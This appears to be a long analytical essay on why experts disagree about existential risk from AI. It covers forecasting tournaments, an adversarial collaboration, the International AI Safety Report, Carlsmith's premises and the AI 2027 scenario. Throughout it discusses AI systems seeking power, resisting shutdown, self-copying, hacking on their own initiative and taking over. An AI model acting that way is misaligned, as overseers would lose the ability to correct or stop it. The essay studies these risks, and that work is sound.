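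The lack of correlation between accuracy and views on risk supports him only weakly. With only 38 questions, many of them easy for anyone who predicted no change, the scores are a noisy measure of skill, and noise makes a real correlation look smaller. One reader of the institute's announcement noted that some forecasters with excellent records, including the group Samotsvety and the forecasting site Metaculus, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the superforecasters did. But the reader admitted that these were a handful of cases, which they might have noticed because they held similar views themselves.

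Low probabilities also make forecasts of extinction hard to check. Suppose the world faced 100 independent dangers, each as likely as extinction from AI by 2100. The chance that none of them happened would be 68% if the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% were right, and 5% if the experts' estimate of 3% were right. It would therefore take about 100 such cases to favour one group convincingly, and there is only one. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that the usual tournament format suits existential risk badly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly.

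A good record on near-term questions is a reason to trust a forecaster's view of how fast AI will advance, but very little reason to trust their view of how likely an advanced system is to cause a catastrophe. The next large batch of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. If he does, that would be evidence against the superforecasters' view of AI progress, but it wouldn't settle what AGI will go on to do.

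People who need a risk estimate have to choose between the experts' and the superforecasters' figures or use both. Clancy wanted to know whether faster science does more good than harm, given that it might help someone build a biological weapon. He estimates that experts put the annual risk of extinction from such dangers 140 times higher than superforecasters do, so his answer could depend on which group he believed. He leans towards the superforecasters. Karger would prefer analysts to try both figures and admit they are uncertain if the conclusion changes.

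### Whether published forecasts change researchers' minds

Neither the tournament nor the panel tested whether AI researchers change their beliefs when they see published forecasts. The nearest evidence comes from the tournament, where participants saw each other's forecasts and reasons for months, were paid to debate, and mostly kept their views. Even Karger, who helped run it, said the results hadn't changed his own beliefs about the risks much. A researcher who glances at a median forecast in a news story seems less likely to change her mind, unless she has no firm view to begin with.

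Forecasts could still improve a debate without changing anyone's estimate of the risk of catastrophe. Karger hopes people will use them as a reference point and say where they disagree and why. A researcher who expects AI progress to stall can also compare her own forecasts with the scored ones. To test whether this makes researchers more accurate, investigators could show a random half of a group how earlier forecasts of AI progress had turned out. They would then ask everyone for new forecasts, on questions that don't all depend on how fast AI advances, and score those a year later.

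## Structured disagreement between sceptics and the concerned

The 2022 tournament left open whether people's views would have converged if they had talked to each other. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a smaller, more intensive format called an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree conduct a joint study under rules they agree in advance. In this case, the organisers set most of the rules. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes how 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI spent eight weeks trying to find out why they disagreed.

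### Who took part, and what they did

All 11 sceptics had taken part in the tournament, where they put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and stood out for their reasoning. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts in a relevant field. For the concerned group, the organisers looked for people likely to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. They began with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI.

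Neither group represents AI researchers as a whole. Many of the concerned participants came from one network, where people may have picked up their views from each other. The sceptics were mostly skilled generalists, unlike AI researchers such as LeCun or Xing. The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, so they probably chose people with settled opinions. A researcher who had never thought much about the question might have changed their mind more.

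The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this as human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. This definition is much narrower than the one in the AI Impacts question, which also counts permanent disempowerment. The organisers' definition excludes a future in which AI systems take power but leave billions of people alive and reasonably well off.

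Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Moderators sat in on about 35 of these calls, and the rest of the discussion took place on a forum. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. The sceptics also got extra reading, including a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and most of them attended three question sessions with experts on AI risk. So the project is a better test of whether the case for concern persuades sceptics than of whether the sceptical case persuades the concerned.

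### How the estimates changed

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001%–2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4%–55% |

The concerned group's median estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 170 times at the end. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one only corrected a typo.

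Much of this movement had little to do with the other side's arguments. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited this political and public response as a reason, including one who went from 60% to 30%. Another of the three had also thought more deeply about regulation, which the project may have prompted. A fourth participant had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, and a fifth gave no reason. The sixth had come to think that an AI takeover was more likely relative to an existential catastrophe as the project defined it, and so may have been just as worried as before.

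The organisers had no comparison group of similar people who spent the same two months without debating, so they can't say how much the estimates would have fallen anyway. The 5-point drop in the concerned group's median is therefore at best weak evidence that the format persuades people.

### Did the two sides understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues consider four explanations for the lasting disagreement. The simplest is that people hadn't engaged with each other's arguments. Some readers had suspected this of the tournament's superforecasters.

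At the end of the project, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and the lists matched well. The concerned participants knew that sceptics thought extinction would require many things to go wrong, believed killing everyone would be very hard, and distrusted arguments without real-world examples. The sceptics could explain why alignment might be hard and why competition might make companies careless. One sceptic, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake, wrote his summary as a complaint from the concerned side, accusing his own team of smugness and of having no good answer to instrumental convergence.

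Both groups therefore seem to have come close to stating the other side's case in terms it would accept. But the organisers judged this themselves and didn't ask participants whether the other group had understood them. Some participants said unprompted that it hadn't. People can also repeat an argument correctly without seeing why anyone finds it convincing. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence that misunderstanding doesn't explain the disagreement "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another, and "moderate" seems right.

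Still, the result counts against the idea that sceptics would worry if they heard the arguments. These sceptics heard them for a median of 80 hours and could repeat them afterwards, but their median estimate rose by only 0.02 percentage points.

### Measuring a crux

Another explanation is that the two groups expected different things in the next few years. If so, they should be able to name events that would narrow their disagreement. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for such cruxes. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts, then chose four for about an hour's work each. All but one of the questions concerned events by 2030.

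Rosenberg and colleagues wanted questions whose answers would change people's minds a lot on average, weighted by how likely each answer was. They call this average the value of information. People often use the word "crux" differently, for something that would change their minds a great deal even if it is very unlikely to happen.

Suppose a concerned participant gives catastrophe a 25% chance. She thinks some event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, her estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will rise to 29.7%. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, these two estimates average 25% (0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7%). If they averaged anything else, she would already expect to change her mind in a particular direction and should do so now. To save time, the organisers asked people only for their estimate if the event happened and used this rule to calculate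 the other.

To measure how much she would learn, Rosenberg and colleagues use the logarithmic score, which grades a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happened. If her estimate moves from p to q, and q is the better-informed figure, her expected gain is

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

With base-10 logarithms, the gain is about 0.054 if the event happens and 0.0025 if it doesn't. The value of information is the weighted average, 0.2 × 0.054 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or about 0.013. Knowing for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe would be worth 0.244 to her on the same scale, so learning whether the event happens is worth about 5% as much.

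That sounds small partly because the scale is logarithmic. In percentage points, the event would move her estimate by 7.5 on average, a fifth of the 37.5 points the oracle would move it. Many sceptics gave tiny probabilities, and Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic scale because they thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often mattered more than one from 15% to 18%.

The example matches the study's findings. The single most useful question was about 5% as useful as an oracle for the median concerned participant, and nearly 10% for the median sceptic. The example also closely resembles a real question from the study, which asked whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that their catastrophe estimates had halved. The median concerned participant gave this a 20% chance and would lower their own catastrophe estimate to 6% if it happened.

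Some questions that people often argue about had no informational value for the median member of either group. One was whether the American economy would grow by at least 4% a year until 2030, and another was whether the government would require companies to test AI systems before deploying them.

### Why the best shared crux closes so little of the gap

A question can be very informative for one side without bringing the two sides closer. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also calculated each question's value of discrimination, which measures how much the answer is expected to reduce the disagreement between two people. They calculated it for all 121 pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant.

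The best shared crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan how to copy themselves, could acquire resources, and could avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. This question, in its quick or longer version, was the best crux for 49 of the 121 pairs, while the runner-up was best for only seven.

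Blake and a concerned participant called Yael were the median pair on this question.

| | Chance that evaluators find these abilities | Estimate now | Estimate if they do | Estimate if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap (percentage points) | | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

Blake and Yael disagree about how likely the finding is, so Rosenberg and colleagues use a compromise probability of about 22%, based on the geometric mean of the pair's odds. Weighting the two possible gaps by this probability gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than the present gap. Rosenberg and colleagues' own measure, which uses logarithms, gives a reduction of 5.35%.

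The reduction is so small because Yael's two possible estimates must average 22.9% when weighted by how likely she thinks the finding is, and Blake's must average 0.20% when weighted by how likely he thinks it is. If they agreed on that probability, the expected gap would stay the same, as long as Yael's estimate remained the higher one. The gap is expected to shrink only because the compromise probability is lower than Yael's 31.5%, which makes it more likely than she thinks that she will end up less worried. Blake's estimate hardly changes either way.

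Learning the answer to a question can bring two people's views much closer only if they disagree strongly about the answer and at least one of them cares a lot about it. Flint, a sceptic, gave the METR finding a 1% chance, while Riley, one of the concerned, gave it 55%. Learning the answer would be expected to remove 23% of their disagreement.

The convergence comes from the more likely case, in which 2030 arrives without evaluators finding these abilities and the concerned participants become a little less worried. If evaluators do find them, Blake and Yael will be further apart in percentage points than they are now. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1% after such a finding, but gave it only a 1% chance. A sceptic at 0.1% can't consistently expect to become much more worried. If she gave more than a 10% chance to ending up above 1%, her present estimate would already have to be higher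 than 0.1%.

The 5% figure is for a single question. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask what people would think if several surprising things happened together, so the events of the whole decade could close more of the gap. Someone might also find a better question, and the institute has invited readers to try.

### Whose change of mind would count

For both groups, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For sceptics this was whether the median superforecaster would put the probability of extinction from AI at 5% or higher, and for the concerned it was the question about the five alignment researchers.

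Each group cared much less about the other's authorities than about its own. The median sceptic wouldn't change her estimate at all if the alignment researchers halved theirs. One sceptic, Gus, said the researchers seem to think very differently from him, so if they can't convince him now, he isn't sure he should follow them later. The question would therefore be expected to increase the disagreement, because if the researchers keep their estimates, the concerned participants will become slightly more worried and the sceptics will be unmoved.

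Deferring to trusted colleagues in this way can be sensible. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly treated a change of mind among their peers as a sign that important new evidence had appeared. But a group can get stuck if its members all wait for each other to change their minds. This deference also shows why Aumann's theorem doesn't lead the two sides to agree. Each side knows the other's estimates but doesn't trust the reasoning behind them.

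### The next thousand years

The third explanation is that the groups expect different things in the long run, although both expect powerful AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the median date given for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics. Three of the 11 sceptics said this would never happen.

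The sceptics had several reasons for expecting such a long delay. Some important tasks might still need people, as with self-driving cars, which took much longer than expected to handle rare situations. Robots might lag behind software, which would make it harder for AI to control physical resources. The median sceptic also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, for example because it cost too much or governments decided against it. The concerned group's median was 4%.

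The groups also disagree about what goals an advanced system would have. Blake pointed out that people kill cockroaches in their homes but have never tried to hunt down every cockroach on earth, so he saw no reason to expect AI to do that to humans. Riley replied in effect that a system that didn't care about people could drive them extinct without aiming to, by taking their energy and materials for its own projects. Other sceptics doubted that violence and deception would help an AI much, since both are risky and use up resources. Stella, on the concerned side, answered that even a system with a limited goal can have reasons to seek power, and that rules to prevent this are hard to write.

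At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years. These were extinction, a 50% fall in the population, and a fall in average human wellbeing to below 4 out of 10. The table gives the median chance that at least one would happen in each period.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
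| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of these by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance of something very bad, and the median sceptic gave 30%. (The columns don't add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median.) This looks like near-agreement compared with the gap between 20% and 0.12%.

Two changes produced this result, a longer period and a broader list of outcomes, and the broader list accounted for much of the effect. For the period before 2100, the sceptics' median was 7.6% for the whole list but only 0.12% for an existential catastrophe. Part of the original dispute was therefore about whether an AI disaster would kill everyone. But the groups also disagreed about disasters that would leave survivors. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned group's median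 was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary made a similar point about definitions. He thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general, and his probabilities were otherwise similar to the concerned group's, so he found the focus on extinction confusing. He also asked whether AI would have "displaced" humans if people chose to follow AI advisers that faithfully served their interests. Different answers to such questions may explain some of the 405-year gap between the groups' dates.

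People who agree on the total risk can still disagree about what to do. Someone who expects most of the danger after 2200 can reasonably leave much of the work to later generations, who will know more about the technology. But the sceptics still took the risk seriously. Gus said that for them "a 1% risk is a high risk", and another sceptic thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of AI killing most of humanity as to a 25% chance. The groups may differ less on policy than their estimates suggest.

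### Arguments with many steps

The last explanation is that the two sides disagreed about how to reason about the future. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that predictions of sudden upheaval usually fail, while the concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on their continents. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people would go on living safely alongside something smarter than themselves.

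Teshi, a concerned participant, gave the clearest account of the difference. Sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned people do the same with the things that must go right for humanity to survive.

Breaking an outcome into a long list of required steps can make it look unlikely, whatever its true probability. If extinction requires five steps, each 40% likely once the earlier ones have happened, its probability is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. If survival requires five steps, each 80% likely on the same condition, its probability is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, which puts extinction at about 67%. None of the individual figures looks absurd, but the two conclusions can't both be right. A careful person would do both calculations and then work out which steps she had misjudged, or whether she had left out other routes to the same outcome.

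The groups also differed in how much they trusted theory. If most people who had thought carefully about alignment agreed by 2030 that someone had solved it in principle, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate of the risk from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic wouldn't change theirs. Sceptics wanted to see AI systems do dangerous things in the real world before giving much weight to arguments that the systems would do them. This is the dispute between Soares and Xing about the standard of proof, and 80 hours of discussion didn't settle it.

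Nobody knows why people differ in this way. Rosenberg and colleagues mention professional training, social incentives and personality as possible reasons. The sceptics, for example, met deadlines more often and spent longer on each question, which might be a sign of conscientiousness. But superforecasters earn that title partly by answering many questions diligently, so the difference may only reflect how the organisers chose the groups.

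### How far to trust the stated cruxes

All these results depend on people knowing how they would react to events that haven't happened, and the project's own findings give reasons to doubt that they do. Participants made quick forecasts of whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second worse than the first, and the median concerned participant said such disasters would raise her estimate to 37%. When the organisers asked for an hour's thought on the same question, the median answer was 17%, lower than the group's starting point, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Presumably some people thought the disasters would frighten governments into acting, while others thought they would show that control had already failed.

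The concerned participants also misjudged how they would react to politics. Most said that new AI policies would make little difference to their estimates. After politicians began to pay attention, however, three of these participants lowered their estimates and gave that attention as a reason.

People can disagree even about whether an event should raise or lower their estimate of the risk. The only question about a later date was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070. The groups' median forecasts were far apart, at 43% and 2%. But across both groups, ten people said such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took it as a sign of dangerously capable AI, and others as a sign that people had learned to control AI. Debates about AI and growth are usually about whether the boom will come, but these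 answers suggest that what it would mean for safety is at least as unsettled.

### What later events can settle

Most of the cruxes have a deadline in 2030. A yes on the METR question is hard to reach, because evaluators must find all three abilities, in real conditions or in tests that closely resemble them. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the project said that one of the criteria is much harder to meet than the others for models built to run on specialised hardware, since people would need a team of engineers to do the same. A model could therefore be quite dangerous before the answer was yes.

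Another crux shows how hard it can be to agree that an event has happened. This crux is whether developers will try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it seeks power, and qualifying behaviour includes hacking on its own initiative. The break-in at Hugging Face looks very much like this, but if LeCun is right that the agents only did what people had asked, they arguably didn't act on their own initiative. And if the question requires a company to disable the system itself, stopping a particular run isn't enough.

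Even a clear yes wouldn't have brought the groups together. In 2023 the median sceptic said a yes would put their estimate at 0.20%, and the median concerned participant said 30%. Rosenberg and colleagues recognised in advance that the groups might be imagining different events. Sceptics who were asked about an AI resisting shutdown may have pictured a harmless case that only technically met the definition, while concerned participants pictured something frightening. The groups could therefore react identically to the real event despite their very different predictions. Asking the same 22 people again would show whether they did, and would be more informative than their predictions of how they would react.

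### Adversarial collaborations in other sciences

The modest result is less surprising given the record of adversarial collaborations in other fields. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked scientists who had tried the method what they thought of it. They contacted 87 scientists from 18 projects, mostly in psychology and economics, and 29 from 13 projects replied. The topics included loss aversion, political prejudice, and whether moving one's eyes from side to side helps memory.

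Most respondents found these projects harder than ordinary ones, because the two sides had to argue over every choice of method. Serious conflicts were rare, and most thought the research was better as a result. They seldom gave up their original theory. More often, they better understood when each side's theory held. "No, people don't seem to change their minds much," one wrote, adding that they just become slightly more open-minded.

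These accounts probably make the method look better than it is. Everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a project, so the accounts leave out anyone who gave up. Isch and colleagues relied on the scientists' own opinions of their work. Tetlock has long promoted adversarial collaboration and helped run the one on AI, so he isn't a neutral judge of either.

The scientists had a major advantage over the people arguing about AI because they could design an experiment together and look at the result. One team discovered that its own choice of analysis was partly responsible for its conflict with an existing model, and its members changed their minds. The 22 participants in the AI project had only each other's arguments, and Rosenberg and colleagues point out that discussion alone gave them little new evidence about what AI will do.

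Sceptics and concerned researchers could jointly test some parts of the dispute, such as whether current models resist being shut down and, if so, whether they do it for the reasons given by the theory of instrumental convergence. They would have to agree beforehand on what counts as resistance, which would at least prevent arguments like the one over Hugging Face. But Blake's answers suggest that a positive result might achieve little, since he would hardly change his estimate even if models were found to have all three abilities in the METR question.

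## Joint reports, statements and scenarios

After eight weeks, the 22 participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's project could at least describe their disagreement precisely. Other people have tried to write an account of AI risk that thousands of researchers and officials could share. The most ambitious attempt is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments agreed to support at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023.

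### How the International AI Safety Report is written

The British government asked Yoshua Bengio to chair the *International AI Safety Report*. The first full edition (2025) had 96 contributors. Bengio and colleagues published the second in February 2026. Both summarise research without recommending policies.

More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. Outside specialists commented on early drafts, and a panel of experts nominated by over 30 governments and international organisations then reviewed a full draft. It was also reviewed by senior advisers, civil society groups and companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, whose products the report assesses. The companies could object to a sentence, but the writers decided whether to change it.

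The advisers hold very different views. They include Geoffrey Hinton; Thomas Dietterich, who criticized the AI Impacts survey; and Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay arguing that AI will change society gradually, as earlier technologies did. Neither edition lists Yann LeCun as a writer or senior adviser. The 2025 panel included a nominee from the US Department of Commerce, while the 2026 panel had no American nominee, though many of the writers work in the United States.

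The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first report. Bengio had the final say on its scope, writers and wording. If the nominees couldn't agree, he decided, and anyone who still objected could ask for a footnote or an appendix entry. No single government could therefore strike out a sentence, which avoids the blocking version of the unilateralist's curse. But these rules give a lot of power to one person, who isn't neutral. While chairing the first report, he also defended his own concern about catastrophe in the essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*.

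### How it marks disagreement

Bengio and colleagues write that AI systems could escape human control only if they had the necessary abilities, tended to use them against people's wishes, and operated somewhere that gave them the opportunity. They trace experts' disagreement about the risk to these three conditions. Separating the conditions helps readers see what the argument is about, since one person may doubt that systems will ever be capable enough while another trusts developers to notice bad behaviour in time.

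Bengio and colleagues write that "some experts" consider loss of control implausible and others think it likely enough to deserve attention. A reader can't tell from this how many experts are on each side, because "some" could mean a twentieth of the field or half of it.

Climate scientists have a more exact method for handling disagreement, which Bommasani (2025) describes in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*. Authors at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) meet repeatedly and try to reach agreement through discussion, without voting. If they can't agree, they express their uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical ranges ("likely", for example, means a probability of at least 66%). They can also describe competing interpretations and attach dissenting comments.

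Bommasani helped write both editions of the safety report and thinks it is the best available summary of the evidence. But he argues that nobody in AI does the separate job of forming a consensus, and he wants the NeurIPS conference to try. The IPCC's vocabulary would help with questions on which experts roughly agree. It would help little with the probability of extinction, where a range wide enough to satisfy both LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy would run from about 0% to 99%. To represent expert opinion accurately, a report would have to show how the estimates are distributed.

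A busy official who reads only the 2026 executive summary may not notice that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. The summary mentions that economists disagree about AI's effect on jobs, but the disagreement about loss of control comes some 60 pages later. The summary does say that current systems can't escape control and that they are improving in relevant ways, but both could be true whether the eventual risk is tiny or enormous.

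Contributors also don't necessarily endorse every sentence. The 2025 contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". Both editions carry a disclaimer that the text doesn't necessarily represent the Chair's views, so "100 experts agree" is a poor summary of either edition.

The report also ages quickly. The team stopped writing the first edition on 5 December 2024. Before it came out in January, OpenAI announced results from its o3 model, and Bengio added a note admitting that o3 had done well on a reasoning test he had until recently thought was out of reach.

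### Who reads it, and what they do with it

There seems to be no independent study of whether people who read the report understand the risks better. The organisers claim on the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) website that it is "already shaping debates", but they have an interest in saying so. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page on the panel, members are expected to promote the findings in their own countries, which at least gives the report a route to officials.

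Other groups cite the report. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes its passage on how much experts disagree about loss of control, and argues that this disagreement is a reason to develop better ways of assessing the risk. The report was less successful at the Paris summit in February 2025. It was meant to inform the summit, but Knott (2025) writes in *2025 AI Safety Report*, a set of seminar slides from New Zealand, that this "didn't happen". US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead of AI safety. This is only one summit, though, and a report can inform officials without changing what their leaders say on stage.

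In July 2026 a 40-member United Nations panel published its own assessment, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Like the first report, it describes an "evidence dilemma" facing policymakers. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, and at least four other members contributed to the 2025 safety report, so the two assessments are not fully independent. The shared term may reflect this overlap rather than the first report's influence on other experts.

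Agreement between reports would be more informative if their authors were more varied. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites advice from Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis to produce several complementary reports with varied contributors. They were mainly thinking of countries' different priorities and expertise, but the same approach could let sceptics lead their own report.

### Carlsmith's six premises

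A joint report can describe a disagreement without showing how much each part of it matters. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to show how much each part matters in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a long report for Open Philanthropy. He split the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

| Premise, by 2070 (shortened) | Probability | Product so far |
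|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their situation | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do very serious damage, such as over $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
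| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith therefore put the risk at about 5%. This estimate excludes some catastrophes, such as those caused by misuse or occurring after 2070.

Because he multiplies the probabilities, doubling any one of them doubles the result. Someone who gives premise 3 a probability of 80% but otherwise agrees with him gets 10.3%. Raising the probability of each of the first five premises by eight percentage points also gives 10.3%, and lowering each by eight points gives 2.3%. Few people could say why they chose 40% for a premise rather than 48%, so the method can't distinguish a risk of 2% from one of 10%.

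In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. That is a big change in about a year, but such small shifts can easily produce it.

The most common objection, which also applies to the sceptics' lists of steps, is that long chains produce low probabilities almost automatically. Eliezer Yudkowsky's favourite example is from August 2015, when the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall, and Trump won. His win doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but the stages were clearly related. A candidate who survives the first three is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the fourth should be raised.

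People who use Carlsmith's chain can make the same mistake. He gives premise 4 a probability of 65% if the first three are true. Without that assumption, his probability is about 14%, because it includes the chance that nobody builds such systems. Someone who used 14% for premise 4 would count that chance twice and get a total of about 1%.

Nate Soares made a related criticism in his review of the report. He thought Carlsmith's premises made disaster seem to require several separate misfortunes, whereas he saw most of them as results of the same underlying difficulty. In the chain's defence, Soares was free to enter higher probabilities, and he did. Open Philanthropy published his and other reviewers' figures, and the totals ranged from far below 1% to over 75%. The shared list of premises didn't lead the reviewers to similar estimates, but it let readers see which premises they disagreed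 about.

### A map, and 17 interviews

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR), whose summary report came out in 2022, drew the debate as a network, because real arguments branch and a chain shows only one route to catastrophe. Each box is a disputed claim, such as that AI progress will be sudden, and arrows show which other claims it affects. The map developed from a diagram that Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published in 2019. The project used software that can carry probabilities along the arrows, so a user who changes her mind about one claim can see what else should change.

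Unlike a chain, a map can show that several routes lead to the same disaster and that one fact affects many claims at once. But a map with dozens of boxes needs dozens of conditional probabilities, and people find even six hard to judge. MTAIR's report is mainly about the structure of the debate, so it shows what people could disagree about more than what they believe. It's also unclear how many researchers have used the map to settle an argument.

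A map of published work also misses what people haven't written down. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, an interviewer asked 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 how they expected human-level AI to arrive, how it might cause a catastrophe, and what their field had got wrong. The interviewer asked them to give their own view of the world rather than defer to others, which is sensible if the aim is to find out whether a group of people has been copying one another's views.

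They agreed much less than outsiders might expect. Seven accepted, to some degree, the standard story in which a misaligned system takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Others worried more about extreme inequality or about institutions slowly collapsing. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, while four expected something quite different. One of the four, Daniel Filan, recalled that when the Go-playing program AlphaGo was the great success, people expected general intelligence to look like AlphaGo. He suspected people were making the same mistake with language models.

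The participants also disagreed about the field's mistakes. Some criticised its insularity, its reliance on theory, or a lack of independent thought, and some thought campaigning for a pause had been unhelpful.

These counts are minimums, because the interviewer didn't raise every topic with everyone. The interviewer also chose participants partly for their diversity of opinion, which would exaggerate the disagreement. But nobody from MIRI was available, and everyone approached already took existential risk from AI somewhat seriously, so the interviews don't cover the full range of opinion. They are good evidence that people who agree that AI could be catastrophic can disagree about nearly everything else.

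### What a signature reveals

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the best-known statement on AI risk, which is one sentence long. Its many signatories agreed that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. They included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

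A signatory might think the chance of extinction is 1% or 90%, since either could justify making it a priority, and might fear terrorists more than runaway machines. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), an early version of Bengio's report, counts several hundred AI researchers among the signatories but notes that the statement doesn't explicitly mention loss of control. The statement also doesn't ask anyone to stop building AI, so company heads could sign it and continue their work. Some critics think they signed because talk of dangerous power advertises their products. Their signatures can't show whether the critics are right, because executives who were sincerely worried could have signed the same statement.

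The number of signatures shows very little about the field as a whole, because nobody knows how many people saw the statement and declined. Suppose 40% of researchers are seriously worried about extinction. If 5% of the worried ones sign, and 1% of the others do, then the chance that a signatory is worried is

(0.40 × 0.05) / (0.40 × 0.05 + 0.60 × 0.01) ≈ 77%.

Someone who didn't sign still has a 39% chance of being worried, almost the same as for the whole field. A long list of names is therefore consistent with either most researchers or very few being worried. An anonymous survey is a much better way to find out which is true, even if only 10% respond.

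Unlike an anonymous survey, a public statement shows colleagues that particular, respected people are willing to be seen taking the risk seriously. This could end the kind of silence that pluralistic ignorance produces, and the organisers said they wanted to open up discussion in this way. Nobody appears to have measured whether researchers spoke more freely afterwards. ChatGPT had come out six months earlier, so it would be hard to separate the statement's effect from that of ChatGPT's release.

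Joint texts have kept appearing, including the statement "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 and a paper by 22 authors on 28 September. Authorship is usually better evidence of a person's views than a signature, because authors can argue over the wording before they put their names to it. But when a text makes many claims, a name is weaker evidence that the person agrees with any particular one. Someone who signs a single sentence presumably accepts it, while an author of a long paper may have tolerated a paragraph she disliked because the rest seemed important.

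### AI 2027

A scenario commits its authors to many more specific claims than a joint statement does. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. The company's AI systems take over its programming and then its research, so each new system arrives faster than the last. In one of the story's two endings, the company keeps going at full speed and the AI eventually kills everyone, while in the other the company slows down and people keep control.

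The scenario in AI 2027 is much less likely as a whole than any single event in it, because every detail could turn out differently. Readers tend to feel that details make a story more likely, since they make it easier to imagine. Its authors knew this and presented the scenario as one plausible path. Some of them also expected the key advances to come later than the title suggests. Kokotajlo's median at the time was 2028.

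But the details make the scenario easier to check than a statement or a probability of extinction. In February 2026 the authors graded their predictions for 2025. They judged that progress on the things they could measure was very roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario, and that most of their qualitative predictions were on track.

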